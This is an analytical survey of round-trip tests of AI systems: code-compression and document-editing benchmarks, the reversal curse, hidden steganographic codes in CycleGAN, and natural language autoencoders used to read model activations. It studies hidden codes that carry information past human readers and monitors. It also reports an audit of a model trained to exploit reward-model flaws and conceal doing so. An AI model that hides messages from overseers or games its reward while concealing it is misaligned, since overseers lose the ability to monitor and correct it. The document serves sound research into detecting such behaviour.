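Programs are easier to compare than paragraphs because a tester can run the original and the reconstruction and see whether they do the same thing. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024) uses this to test models that describe a piece of code in English, then write code from the description. Models that scored higher also tended to do better on established coding tests, and the method also works on code for which nobody has written a test problem.

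Min and colleagues (2023) built a longer chain, IdentityChain, that goes from a specification to code, back to a specification, and then to code again. They found that a model's code and its specification could each look right alone but not match.

Maveli and colleagues, whose compression experiments came up earlier, wanted something stricter. An English description of a program leaves out variable names and much else, so the most a tester can ask is that the new program behave like the old one. Lossless compression has to return every character. Besides arithmetic coding, their benchmark, RoundTripCodeEval, uses three methods:

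- Run-length encoding replaces repeats with counts, so "aaabbbcc" becomes "a3b3c2".
- LZW (after Lempel, Ziv and Welch) builds a dictionary of strings it has already met and replaces later occurrences with numbers.
- Huffman coding gives common characters short patterns of bits and rare ones long patterns.

The test uses 250 synthetic inputs that resemble keyboard patterns, server logs, configuration files and small tables. For each input and method, the model must complete four tasks without running any code. It encodes the text twice, once when it can see the encoding program and once when it can see only the decoding program and has to work out the reverse. It then decodes a correct encoding under the same two conditions. The test covered 15 open models with 1 billion to 33 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and each model had five attempts.

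QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did best. The table gives the percentage of inputs it got right at least once in five attempts.

| Method | Encode, seeing the encoder | Encode, seeing only the decoder | Decode, seeing the decoder | Decode, seeing only the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-length | 57.6 | 66.8 | 53.2 | 61.2 |
| LZW | 18.0 | 18.7 | 12.6 | 15.4 |
| Arithmetic | 27.6 | 41.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
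| Huffman | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 11.1 |

Most of the other models did far worse. Those with fewer than 4 billion parameters scored close to zero on nearly everything, and none of the 15 got a single Huffman encoding right.

Maveli and colleagues conclude that current models lack the "internal coherence" needed to reason about code in both directions. They argue that a model that really understood run-length encoding would use the same understanding to encode and decode, so failure shows that the model was matching patterns instead. A simpler explanation is that the tasks require long, exact computations without running code, and small models make mistakes in them.

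The table supports the plainer explanation, at least for QwQ-32B. In every row, the model does at least as well when it sees only the opposite program, whereas it should do worse if the trouble were in reversing a program. Perhaps it recognizes the method and works from what it already knows, so that it hardly matters which program it sees. Some weaker models do perform worse when they have to invert a program. On run-length encoding, DeepSeek-Coder-33B fell from 9.6% to 0.8% when it had to encode from the decoder alone.

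Length matters a great deal too. On arithmetic coding, nearly every model failed on anything over 100 characters. On run-length encoding, 18 of 19 models in one tally solved "QWERTYUIOP", while none solved a long string of random characters. An incoherent grasp of the method ought to show on ten letters as well. A steady rate of slips wouldn't, but over 200 steps it adds up. A model that gets each step right 99.4% of the time finishes without a mistake in

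$$0.994^{200} \approx 30\%$$

of cases, and QwQ-32B's success rate on a single attempt at run-length encoding was 32%.

The model succeeded on 32% of single attempts and at least once in five attempts 57.6% of the time. If every failure were random and all inputs were equally hard, the second figure would be 85%. Retrying therefore helps a lot, but the model fails on some inputs every time, presumably the long ones, given the effect of length.

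The instructions probably made the task harder. They told the model to check its answer with a round trip before replying, but also to leave out any explanation or reasoning. A model like QwQ-32B can work through the check before it replies, but an ordinary chat model that leaves out its reasoning has nowhere to do so. In effect, many of the 15 models had to compress a page of text without writing out any intermediate steps.

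Maveli and colleagues also scored encoding more leniently than decoding. They counted an arithmetic encoding as correct if it came within 0.001 of the right number, but a decoding had to recover every character. Each character narrows the range in which the number can lie, and in ordinary text about three characters narrow it to less than a thousandth. A model could therefore pass the encoding test by working through three characters and ignoring the other several hundred. This difference in scoring probably accounts for much of the gap between 27.6% and 2.3%, in addition to the limited precision of the stored number.

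Huffman encoding has the opposite problem, because a model could build a valid code and still get zero. Many Huffman codes are equally good for a given text, since the method has to break ties between equally common characters, but only the reference program's choice counts as correct. This scoring may explain why all 15 models failed at every length, a pattern that random slips alone wouldn't produce.

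Evaluating the claim about coherence also requires the combined round-trip success rate, which the paper doesn't give. Maveli and colleagues write that models often pass the separate tasks and fail the combined round trip, but their scores are for the separate tasks. On run-length coding, QwQ-32B succeeded on a single attempt 32.0% of the time when encoding and 26.1% when decoding. If its errors in the two directions were independent, it would complete both steps about 8% of the time. The combined rate would have to be lower than that to show that the two directions were inconsistent with each other.

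Fine-tuning brought larger gains than the paper's word for them, "modest", would suggest. The researchers recorded every step of the reference programs, had another model rewrite the records as ordinary reasoning, and trained QwQ-32B on fewer than 100 examples per method. These are its scores for encoding and decoding with the matching program in view, again over five attempts:

| Method | Encode, before | Encode, after | Decode, before | Decode, after |
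|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-length | 57.6 | 80.0 | 53.2 | 76.5 |
| LZW | 18.0 | 87.5 | 12.6 | 62.5 |
| Arithmetic | 27.6 | 78.6 | 2.3 | 30.8 |
| Huffman | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 35.0 |

These figures need some caution because the test sets after training look tiny. The 78.6% and 30.8% for arithmetic coding match 11 out of 14 and 4 out of 13. The earlier scores also seem to leave out some inputs, since the unrounded decoding scores of 2.31% and 2.89% aren't possible with 250 inputs but match 4 and 5 out of 173. If the missing inputs were the long ones, all these scores are too high. Still, a jump from 18.0% to 87.5% after a few dozen worked examples is hard to reconcile with a deep inability to reason in both directions.

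Self-review helped less. QwQ-32B criticized and then revised its own answers on a subset of the arithmetic coding tasks. One round improved results, most of all on tasks that required inverting a program, but a second added little. The procedure favored the model because it stopped once an answer was right, so a correct answer could not be revised into a wrong one. Maveli and colleagues take the plateau as a sign of a fundamental misunderstanding, but it could also be that rereading is a poor way to find small errors. People also struggle to find a wrong digit by rereading a long calculation, and they usually redo it by another method.

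All 15 models are small by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about current frontier models. The ban on running code also does not reflect how people use frontier models. The run-length programs are only a few lines long, and a model that could execute them would make few mistakes.

### Editing documents

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested larger models on tasks closer to office work. They simulated a person who gives a model a document for one edit after another and never checks the result. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of document, including recipes, subtitles, textile patterns, crystal structures and accounts. The starting documents are real ones from the internet, mostly a few thousand words or less.

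Every edit comes with an instruction for reversing it. For example, the model is told to split the ledger of a non-profit called Hack Club into a separate file for each expense category, and the reverse instruction is to merge the files in date order. Some edits, such as rearranging the sections of a report, would ordinarily lose information, so the model also has to save the original order in a separate file. The tasks are designed so that every edit can be reversed without error. Each step takes place in a fresh session, which also contains several related but irrelevant documents, as a real work folder might.

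For the comparison, Laban and colleagues wrote a separate scoring program for each kind of document. The one for recipes extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, and gives them 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms costs nothing, while changing it to 800 grams costs a lot. General measures of similarity missed most of this. Even GPT 5.4, acting as a judge, captured no more than a quarter of the variation in the specialized scores. (Lost in Translation relies on a model as its judge, though spotting a changed meaning in a short passage is presumably easier than spotting a changed figure in a ledger.)

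The researchers ran 19 models through ten round trips each. A score of 100 means that the document came back intact.

| Model | After 1 round trip | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2 | 74.9 | 66.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
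| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 46.1 | 35.5 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

On average, the top three models lost 25% and all 19 lost about half. Results after one round trip are a poor predictor of results after ten. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 score nearly the same after the first but are 16 points apart after the tenth. This is a good reason to test models on chains of round trips, as Hong and colleagues also did, although their three round trips might have been too few to separate these two models.

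The losses slow down over repeated round trips. If GPT 5.4 had kept 94.3% of the remaining content on each trip, it would have had 56% left after ten, but it had 71.5%. In a longer run of 50 round trips, the losses kept slowing but never stopped, and GPT 5.4 ended just below 60%. Part of the reason seems to be that some content is fragile and is lost early. Repetition may also help, since most documents come with fewer than ten edits and the same ones get reused, though models kept making new mistakes on edits they had already done.

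Occasional large drops, in which a document lost 10 points or more in a single round trip, accounted for roughly four fifths or more of the total loss, so the gradual decline in the averages is misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one such drop in 38% of its runs. Weaker models mainly deleted content, whereas frontier models mainly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder for a reader to notice.

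Scores depended heavily on the type of document. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models scored 98 or more after ten round trips. No model scored that high in more domains than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so in 11 of the 52. GPT 5.4 did worse on longer documents, finishing with 91 on those of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 60 on those of about 10,000. Removing the irrelevant files raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8.

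Giving the models tools for reading files, writing files and running code made them slightly worse, with GPT 5.4 dropping to 68.3. Slips in copying could still be the problem. A program copies perfectly, but Laban and colleagues had chosen edits that a short program couldn't do alone, and the models often rewrote the files by hand even when they had the tools. GPT 5.4 made fewer than half of its edits by running code.

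After the paper attracted attention, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* set out what the paper does not claim. Laban and his co-authors work at Microsoft, which also sells AI tools for office work. The note puts the loss for strong models at 19% to 34% over the 20 steps, with less than 1% for Python. It describes the benchmark as a stress test of one pattern of work, with little human checking and basic tools. "Corruption" in the paper means lost or altered content, not whether the model completed the task or whether a user would have been satisfied. Microsoft adds that commercial products can reduce the losses by checking the work as they go, which is plausible, though the note gives no figures.

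These scores are dated, and newer models probably lose less. The frontier models in the table are from early 2026, and the final score for OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 with GPT 4o to 71.5 with GPT 5.4, 16 months later.

A model that returned the document unchanged at both steps would score 100, so a high score is evidence of ability only if the model attempted the edit. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 review about 12,400 individual steps, and it judged that the model had attempted all or part of the edit in 94% of them. Among the round trips with the worst scores, the figure was still 82%, so most low scores came from attempts that went wrong. In about one step in six, the model did only part of the edit, which leaves less to undo, so the scores may slightly overstate the models' ability.

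The paper calls the errors silent, meaning that a person who doesn't check the document won't notice them. This doesn't imply that the model concealed them. The score is based on the file, which would be the same whether or not the model knew it had dropped three entries from a ledger.

### Learning in one direction

The way models learn may be part of the problem. Berglund and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained models on invented statements of the form "A is B", such as that a certain person composed a certain piece of music. The models could then complete the sentence when given the person's name, but when asked who composed the piece, they did no better than if they had never seen the sentence.

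The same thing happened with real people. GPT-4 correctly named the mother of a celebrity such as Tom Cruise 79% of the time, but when given the mother's name, it correctly named her famous child 33% of the time.

Language models learn by predicting the next word from the words before it, so training on "A is B" raises the probability of B given A. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of A given B should rise too, but nothing in the training forces this to happen. People have a milder version of the problem. Someone who learned French vocabulary by covering the English column may know that *serin* means canary but be unable to recall the French word for canary.

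The reversal curse applies to what a model has stored in training. If the sentence "A is B" is in the prompt, models can usually reverse it without difficulty. On the return leg of a round trip, the middle message is in the prompt, but the rules for reading it are stored in the network, so the curse can still apply. For example, a model with the word *serin* in its prompt may still need to have learned the link from *serin* to "canary" in training.

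Training in both directions helps. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva et al., 2024) reports that models trained on text in both normal and reversed order did far better on questions that ask for a fact in reverse. Gemma's improvement at reading and writing word problems, after a few thousand examples in both directions, is consistent with this. Ordinary training data also states well-known facts in both directions, so the gap between forward and reversed questions should be widest for obscure facts, such as the names of celebrities' mothers.

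Models can learn a fact in only one direction, so a model that can't undo its work may still have meant what it said. When GPT-4 correctly names Tom Cruise's mother and then fails to name her son, the second answer is a poor reason to doubt the sincerity of the first, because the model can recall the connection only when given his name.

### Failure without a motive

The experiments on translation, code and editing compared models, languages, document sizes, tools and training, but none varied honesty. None gave a model an incentive to misreport a ledger or a run of letters, and none compared models trained to deceive with models that weren't. The results therefore measure reliability and can't show whether dishonest models fail more often than honest ones.

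These results give a rough estimate of how often a model fails when it has no incentive to, which is one of the two numbers needed for a likelihood ratio. In a single round trip in DELEGATE-52, GPT 5.4 lost 10 points or more in 14% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 6.5%. If an auditor asks GPT 5.4 to reorganize and restore a company's accounts and a large piece is missing from the result, the auditor should bear in mind that about one run in seven has a large loss even when no money is at stake.

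## Can a system pass a round trip while the message in the middle is false?

A system can pass a round trip even when the message in the middle is false. If a weather forecaster writes "unlikely" whenever she means an 80% chance, and reads the word back as 80%, her reconstruction error is zero, but she misleads everybody else who reads the forecast.

More trials wouldn't expose her. Let $\pi$ be any rule that swaps messages one for one, such as exchanging "likely" and "unlikely". If a speaker applies the rule after the forward leg and reverses it before the return leg, the two steps cancel:

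$$(g \circ \pi^{-1})\big(\pi(f(x))\big) = g(f(x)).$$

The reconstruction is the same for every $x$, so the error is too. A speaker with eleven words for probability could assign them in $11!$ ways, or about 40 million. All get the same round-trip score, but only one matches ordinary English.

A language model that learned its English from people has no particular reason to adopt such a private code. The risk is greater when developers train the two legs together and reward them for low reconstruction error, because any code that rebuilds the original equally well earns the same reward. It is greater still when the plain message can't hold enough information to rebuild the original, because a code that carries extra information will then score better than plain English.

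### Photographs inside maps

The first clear case came from CycleGAN, the system Zhu and colleagues built to turn horses into zebras in photographs. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. (Steganography is hiding one message inside another.) One photograph included a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The forward leg drew the roof as plain grey on the map, but the return leg put the dots back in the right places.

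Nobody could guess the dots from a grey rectangle, because a map holds much less information than a photograph. A pair of networks that used only the visible map would therefore have a large, unavoidable reconstruction error. An error well below that level suggests that information is getting through some other way. When Chu and colleagues increased the map's contrast, a faint, fine-grained pattern appeared in areas that had looked blank.

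To see how much the return leg relied on this pattern, they added random noise $\varepsilon$ to the map and measured the change in the reconstruction:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(f(x) + \varepsilon) - g(f(x))\|_1 .$$

Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too faint for a person to notice, changed the reconstruction almost as much as any noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, in which neighbouring pixels shift together, did little damage, even though most of what a person sees on a map is smooth variation. The return leg evidently got most of its information from the faint pattern.

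Chu and colleagues could also compute a faint pattern that, when added to almost any map, made the return leg produce a photograph of their choice. The required pattern became weaker during training, which suggests that both networks were adapting to the code.

The visible map in these experiments was still reasonable, but the visible message can also be wrong. In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) trained CycleGAN to turn video game frames into label maps, where each colour stands for a kind of object. The forward leg gave a car the colours for building and tree, yet the return leg restored the car perfectly.

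Most remedies damage the faint signal before the return leg can use it. Bashkirova and colleagues added noise to the middle image during training, so that the penalty became

$$\|g(f(x) + \varepsilon) - x\|_1 ,$$

and a code too faint to survive the noise no longer lowered the error. On videos in which one human figure had to become another, this reduced the error of the middle image itself from 32.5 to 22.2. Removing the code therefore made the translation more accurate. Their second remedy was another network that tries to tell the reconstruction from the original. It worked nearly as well on the videos, at 23.6, but on the game frames the system still hid some information about road markings.

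*Reducing Steganography in Cycle-Consistency GANs* (Porav, Musat and Newman, 2019) puts a de-noising network between the two legs of the round trip. *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues) lists blurring and compression as further options, along with dropping the return trip from the simpler kind of image to the richer one. Its own method deals with information that has no counterpart in the other kind of image, such as the place names on a map paired with an aerial photograph. The method gives this information a separate, explicit channel and adds noise to disrupt any hidden one. On French maps and photographs, its translation error was 22.5, compared with 27.0 for CycleGAN.

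Bashkirova and colleagues also propose a measure of "reconstruction honesty". They replace every colour in a label map with the nearest official label colour, which removes faint variations, and then run the return leg. The result indicates whether the information needed for reconstruction was in the labels or hidden in those variations. "Honesty" here doesn't refer to belief, since an image network isn't stating anything it believes.

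### Putting activations into words

Text has no faint background in which to hide a signal, but two networks trained together can still end up using words in a sense that no reader would recognize. The question became a practical one in May 2026, when researchers at Anthropic published a way to translate a language model's internal states into English and check the translation with a round trip. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, work with activations, the long lists of numbers that a network computes as it processes text. Their method, the natural language autoencoder or NLA, uses three copies of one model:

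1. The target model reads some text. The researchers record its activation $h$ at one word, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbalizer receives $h$ at the point where a word would normally enter the network, along with a fixed instruction to describe it. It writes four or five short passages of English, $y$.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one in question, reads $y$ and produces an activation $g(y)$.

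Training leaves the target model alone and adjusts the other two copies to reduce the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim f(h)}\,\|h - g(y)\|_2^2 .$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, because words can't be adjusted by tiny amounts the way numbers can. It writes explanations, and training makes those with lower reconstruction error more likely.

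To make the loss easier to interpret, the researchers convert it into the fraction of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\|h - \bar h\|_2^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A system that ignores the text and always returns the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't require $y$ to be readable or related to the content of $h$, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out. A verbalizer that starts as a plain copy of the target model writes nonsense, because it has never received a mid-network activation in place of a word. So they gave both the verbalizer and the reconstructor a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions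 from activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This alone explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. In some early runs without the warm start, the explanations turned into garbled text while the score kept rising, as would happen if the two models were developing a private code. A further penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start.

With these precautions, the researchers found little sign of a code in the wording. The variance explained fell only slightly when they paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their passages or translated them into French. It fell much further when they made the explanations coherent by removing claims that contradicted one another. They reasonably attributed the larger drop to lost information. But contradictory claims can't all be true, so some of the information that helped the reconstructor may have been in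 false statements.

False statements were common. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Another model split the explanations into claims and checked each against the text. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were supported, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the subject.

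Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the round trip can separate true claims from false ones by deleting claims one at a time and measuring the increase in reconstruction error. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text raised it more than deleting irrelevant ones. These differences were clear only on average, so reconstruction error is weak evidence of whether any single claim is true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level with further training, although these results would lead one to expect it to fall.

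### Evidence from outside the round trip

Better evidence for NLAs comes from tests that don't depend on the reconstruction error. In one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation at the end of that line repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already picked its rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, "carrots" to "cheese", and "habit" to "house". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference between the two resulting activations, and added it to the model's own activation. About half the time, Opus then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

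This is good evidence against a private code, at least for those words. A person chose the edits by their ordinary English meaning, and the edits had roughly the effect an English speaker would predict. If "rabbit" had been an arbitrary signal between the verbalizer and the reconstructor, we would have no reason to expect "mouse" to produce a mouse.

In a second experiment, the model was asked for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers much more common. The researchers take this as evidence that the explanation captured the model's belief about what would be rewarded. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker reading. The difference between the two activations carries the content of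 the edit, so adding it may work much like adding a sentence to the prompt. On that reading, the experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs.

NLAs have also led researchers to facts they could check elsewhere. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language, and the NLA explanations mentioned that language long before the model used it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples that paired a translated question with an answer still in the original language.

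Their hardest test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained this model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to find the common cause of dozens of the model's odd habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, an auditor with no access to the training data succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. The verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights rather than from the activation it was describing.

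Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest a reason to hope that NLAs would work on a dishonest model. Asking such a model what it is thinking relies on its sincerity, whereas training rewards the verbalizer for conveying everything in the activation, regardless of what the target model would reveal if asked. That seems right, but the reward is for conveying the activation to the reconstructor, and a human reader may need something different.

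Šekrst and Geld base their main objection on the fact that a description can identify a state and still describe it wrongly. If friends call a bald man Curly, the name identifies him to them, but a stranger looking for curly hair won't find him. Similarly, Šekrst and Geld argue, a successful reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to recover the activation, but not that the text is true of it.

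### A warm start from falsehoods

A replication on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, tested this objection directly. The researchers used Anthropic's released training code and changed what Claude wrote for the warm start. Claude described each text as well as it could for the normal version, but for the other it had to make statements that were related to the text but false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims that the trained verbalizers made about 1,000 new texts.

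| | Normal descriptions | False descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The verbalizer that started from falsehoods scored 0.68 on the round trip, close to the normal version's 0.70, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. A tester who saw only these scores could not have told which verbalizer had started from falsehoods. Full training also made the normal version less truthful, even as its round-trip score improved.

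Training did remove some falsehoods. When Claude ended every description with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed, the verbalizer learned to do the same in the warm start but stopped within 100 steps of further training. Explanations had a length limit, and a sentence that is always the same takes up space without helping the reconstructor identify the activation. A false sentence that varies with the activation can help, so training is less likely to remove it.

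The researchers offer two explanations for the false version's high score. One is that a few true fragments may be enough to produce it. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and much of the activation seems to concern that word. One snippet, from a textile workshop advertisement, ended with "wheat". Claude placed the word in an imaginary list of traditional grains and predicted that barley would come next. A judge marks the claim false, but the reconstructor still receives the correct last word. In a side experiment, an NLA whose warm start used only the passage about the last word reached 0.67.

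The false claims may instead follow a pattern. If Claude tends to make one kind of false claim about recipes and another about court cases, the reconstructor can learn to infer the subject from the kind of claim. This would be a private code, and a reader who took the claims literally would not know it existed.

The side experiment suggests that true fragments account for most of the score, but both explanations could be true. A reconstructor trained only on accurate descriptions could separate them, because it should be able to use a correctly quoted word but not a pattern in the lies.

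The researchers used one small, fairly old model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic, so the figures may not carry over to larger models. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 produced far more plausible claims than either of the researchers' NLAs, but explained less of the variance (0.61). That is encouraging for large models, but ranking the three NLAs by reconstruction would put the most truthful one last.

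Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found a similar decline when they trained NLAs on three open models. As reconstruction improved, the share of claims unsupported by the source text rose, as did the number of writing faults. In the four NLAs Anthropic had released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported. Some of those claims may have accurately described what the model expected to come next, which a check against the preceding text can't confirm.

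Yet the same explanations were useful, and they became more informative during training even as they became less accurate. A separate model that saw only the explanation picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues also compared pairs of nearly identical texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". At the start of training, a text's own explanation made the correct answer to a question 2 to 3 times more probable than the other text's explanation did. After a few hundred training steps, the factor was typically 3 to 11.

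### What the reconstruction depends on

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) separates two questions that a single score mixes together: which activation an explanation belongs to, and whether a particular claim in it is true. The experiment used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, with its own reconstructor as the judge. The judge selects whichever explanation produces a reconstruction closer to the real activation, which no human reader would have for comparison.

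On the first question, the judge ranked the right explanation above explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. For the second, another model changed a single claim in each explanation, such as turning a question about trademark compliance into one about copyright. The judge ranked the original above the altered version 60.2% of the time, and the margin of error included the 50% expected from guessing.

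The size of the changes helps to explain this. One false claim moved the reconstruction 0.06 degrees further from the target on average, while a light rewording that kept every claim true moved it 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much. Perhaps the activation, taken near the end of the conversation, did not encode whether the question was about trademark or copyright. In that case the verbalizer had nothing to base the word on, and the loss could not discourage guessing.

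A private code is a different problem, because there the reconstruction does depend on the false claim. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, turns this into a test. Let $r(y)$ be the quality of the reconstruction from explanation $y$, and let $y_{\neg c}$ be the same explanation with claim $c$ changed to a false or different alternative. The claim is grounded if the drop

$$\Delta r(c) = r(y) - r(y_{\neg c})$$

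exceeds a small threshold. A claim that is grounded and false is a candidate for a private code. To confirm it, Dingeto swaps in a reconstructor that has never seen this verbalizer's output. If the claim stops mattering, the two original networks shared a convention that nobody else knew.

Dingeto applied the test to small artificial stories and market scenes where the truth of every statement was known. Private codes appeared in all five runs of standard training. On the affected details, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23% after the swap. True claims kept their effect, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse. In one run, the code used a detail that the target model hadn't yet read when the activation was taken. The verbalizer's sentence about that detail could only be a guess, but the reconstructor had learned to get other information from the sentence.

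In the same kind of test on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. Dingeto treats this as a lower bound because the test misses a lot. The result suggests that this NLA's ordinary weakness is closer to the one Denamganaï found, where the score depends mostly on the general subject and little on the specifics. So the clearest private codes in words come from toy systems, and the evidence for them in full-sized NLAs is indirect.

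### Explaining certificates

Round trips are easier to check when the original is a list of facts. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) uses the certificates that verification software issues when it proves that a process does or doesn't obey a rule. The processes come from financial compliance, and a certificate might list the steps by which a transaction can reach a sanctions check. One small network translates the certificate into English, a second translates the English back, and an ordinary program compares the facts in the two certificates.

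An explanation counts as sound if the rebuilt certificate contains no fact that the original lacked. Omissions are allowed, so the number of facts that survive is reported separately. Of the explanations for 420 test certificates, 90.0% were sound. Among pairings of four large language models, the best used Claude Opus 4.5 in both roles and reached 76.1%.

To reduce the risk that the two networks would develop a private code, Rodriguez and colleagues trained the first network on reference explanations as well as on the round trip, limited it to a vocabulary of 543 words and symbols, and had it copy the names of steps directly from the certificate. In what they call a private-language test, they also damaged the explanations before the second network read them. Without damage, 61.7% were sound. This fell to 17.1% when they swapped two of the step names, 6.2% when they shuffled the words, and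 zero when they replaced the content with random words.

They conclude that these results rule out a private language, but the test shows only that the second network uses the words and their order, and a private code made of words would use them too. If someone shuffled the forecaster's reports, or replaced "unlikely" with a random word, she would also fail to recover her 80%. A revealing test keeps the meaning for an ordinary reader and changes everything else. Chu's noise was revealing because a person couldn't see any difference in the map.

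More reassuringly, the second network rebuilt 96.4% of the certificates without a wrong fact when it read the reference explanations instead of the first network's output. It can therefore read the public language, although it had been trained on explanations from the same templates. With a template left out of training, the whole system was sound 82.4% of the time. These results make an entirely private language unlikely, but the second network might still be reading ordinary English correctly while also responding to a few extra conventions. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully exclude this.

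The system raises its score from 61.7% to the headline 90.0% by choosing among 37 ways of generating each explanation. For many certificates, it picks the explanation from which the second network recovers the most facts. This would favour clear writing, but also any quirks the two networks share. The private-language test used the system without this selection step.

The language-model results also show a small advantage for shared habits. Each of the four models did best when paired with itself, both as writer and as reader. Pairs of the same model averaged 73.7% and mixed pairs 69.7%, although nobody had trained the models together for the task. *The Communication Bottleneck* found no such general advantage for its word problems, but these results suggest that using the same model for both legs can inflate the score by a few points.

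### Guarding against a private code

A separately trained decoder is the most direct safeguard, since a convention between two networks doesn't help a third that never learned it. Anyone else would read the forecaster's "unlikely" as something like 20%. The decoder has to learn from material whose meaning is already known. If a tester trains it on the suspect system's own messages, paired with the originals, it will learn the code. It should also come from a different family of models where possible, because models with the same training may share conventions, much as Brislin's two translators might share a rule for *amigo*. A lower score with the new decoder could just mean that it decodes poorly, so the tester should check, as Dingeto did, that true claims still work.

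Paraphrasing the middle message takes less effort, and tests text much as added noise tests images. It catches codes that depend on the choice or order of words. When Denamganaï had an outside model rewrite the Qwen explanations, the typical reconstruction moved only 2.1% of the way towards the reconstruction for a different conversation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2%, so the reconstructor relies more on word order than on vocabulary. About one rewrite in twenty moved it by more than 25%, and reading the text did not help predict which ones would.

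But a paraphrase preserves false claims. If the forecaster's "unlikely" becomes "improbable", she may well read that as 80% too. If an NLA always mentions a certain king when the text is about a certain dynasty, a French translation of its explanation will mention him too, and the reconstructor can still infer the dynasty from the king. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' good results with paraphrase and translation are therefore evidence that the reconstructor doesn't rely on odd wording, but they provide little evidence about whether the claims are true.

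Someone has to check an explanation's claims to find out whether they are true. Lek and colleagues have one judge answer questions using only the explanation and another compare each claim with the source text. They also tried changing the reward to reflect the whole range of activations an explanation could fit, instead of a single best guess. This slowed the growth of false claims while keeping most of the explanations' usefulness. They note that the new reward could still reinforce unsupported wording, because it doesn't check any claim against the source.

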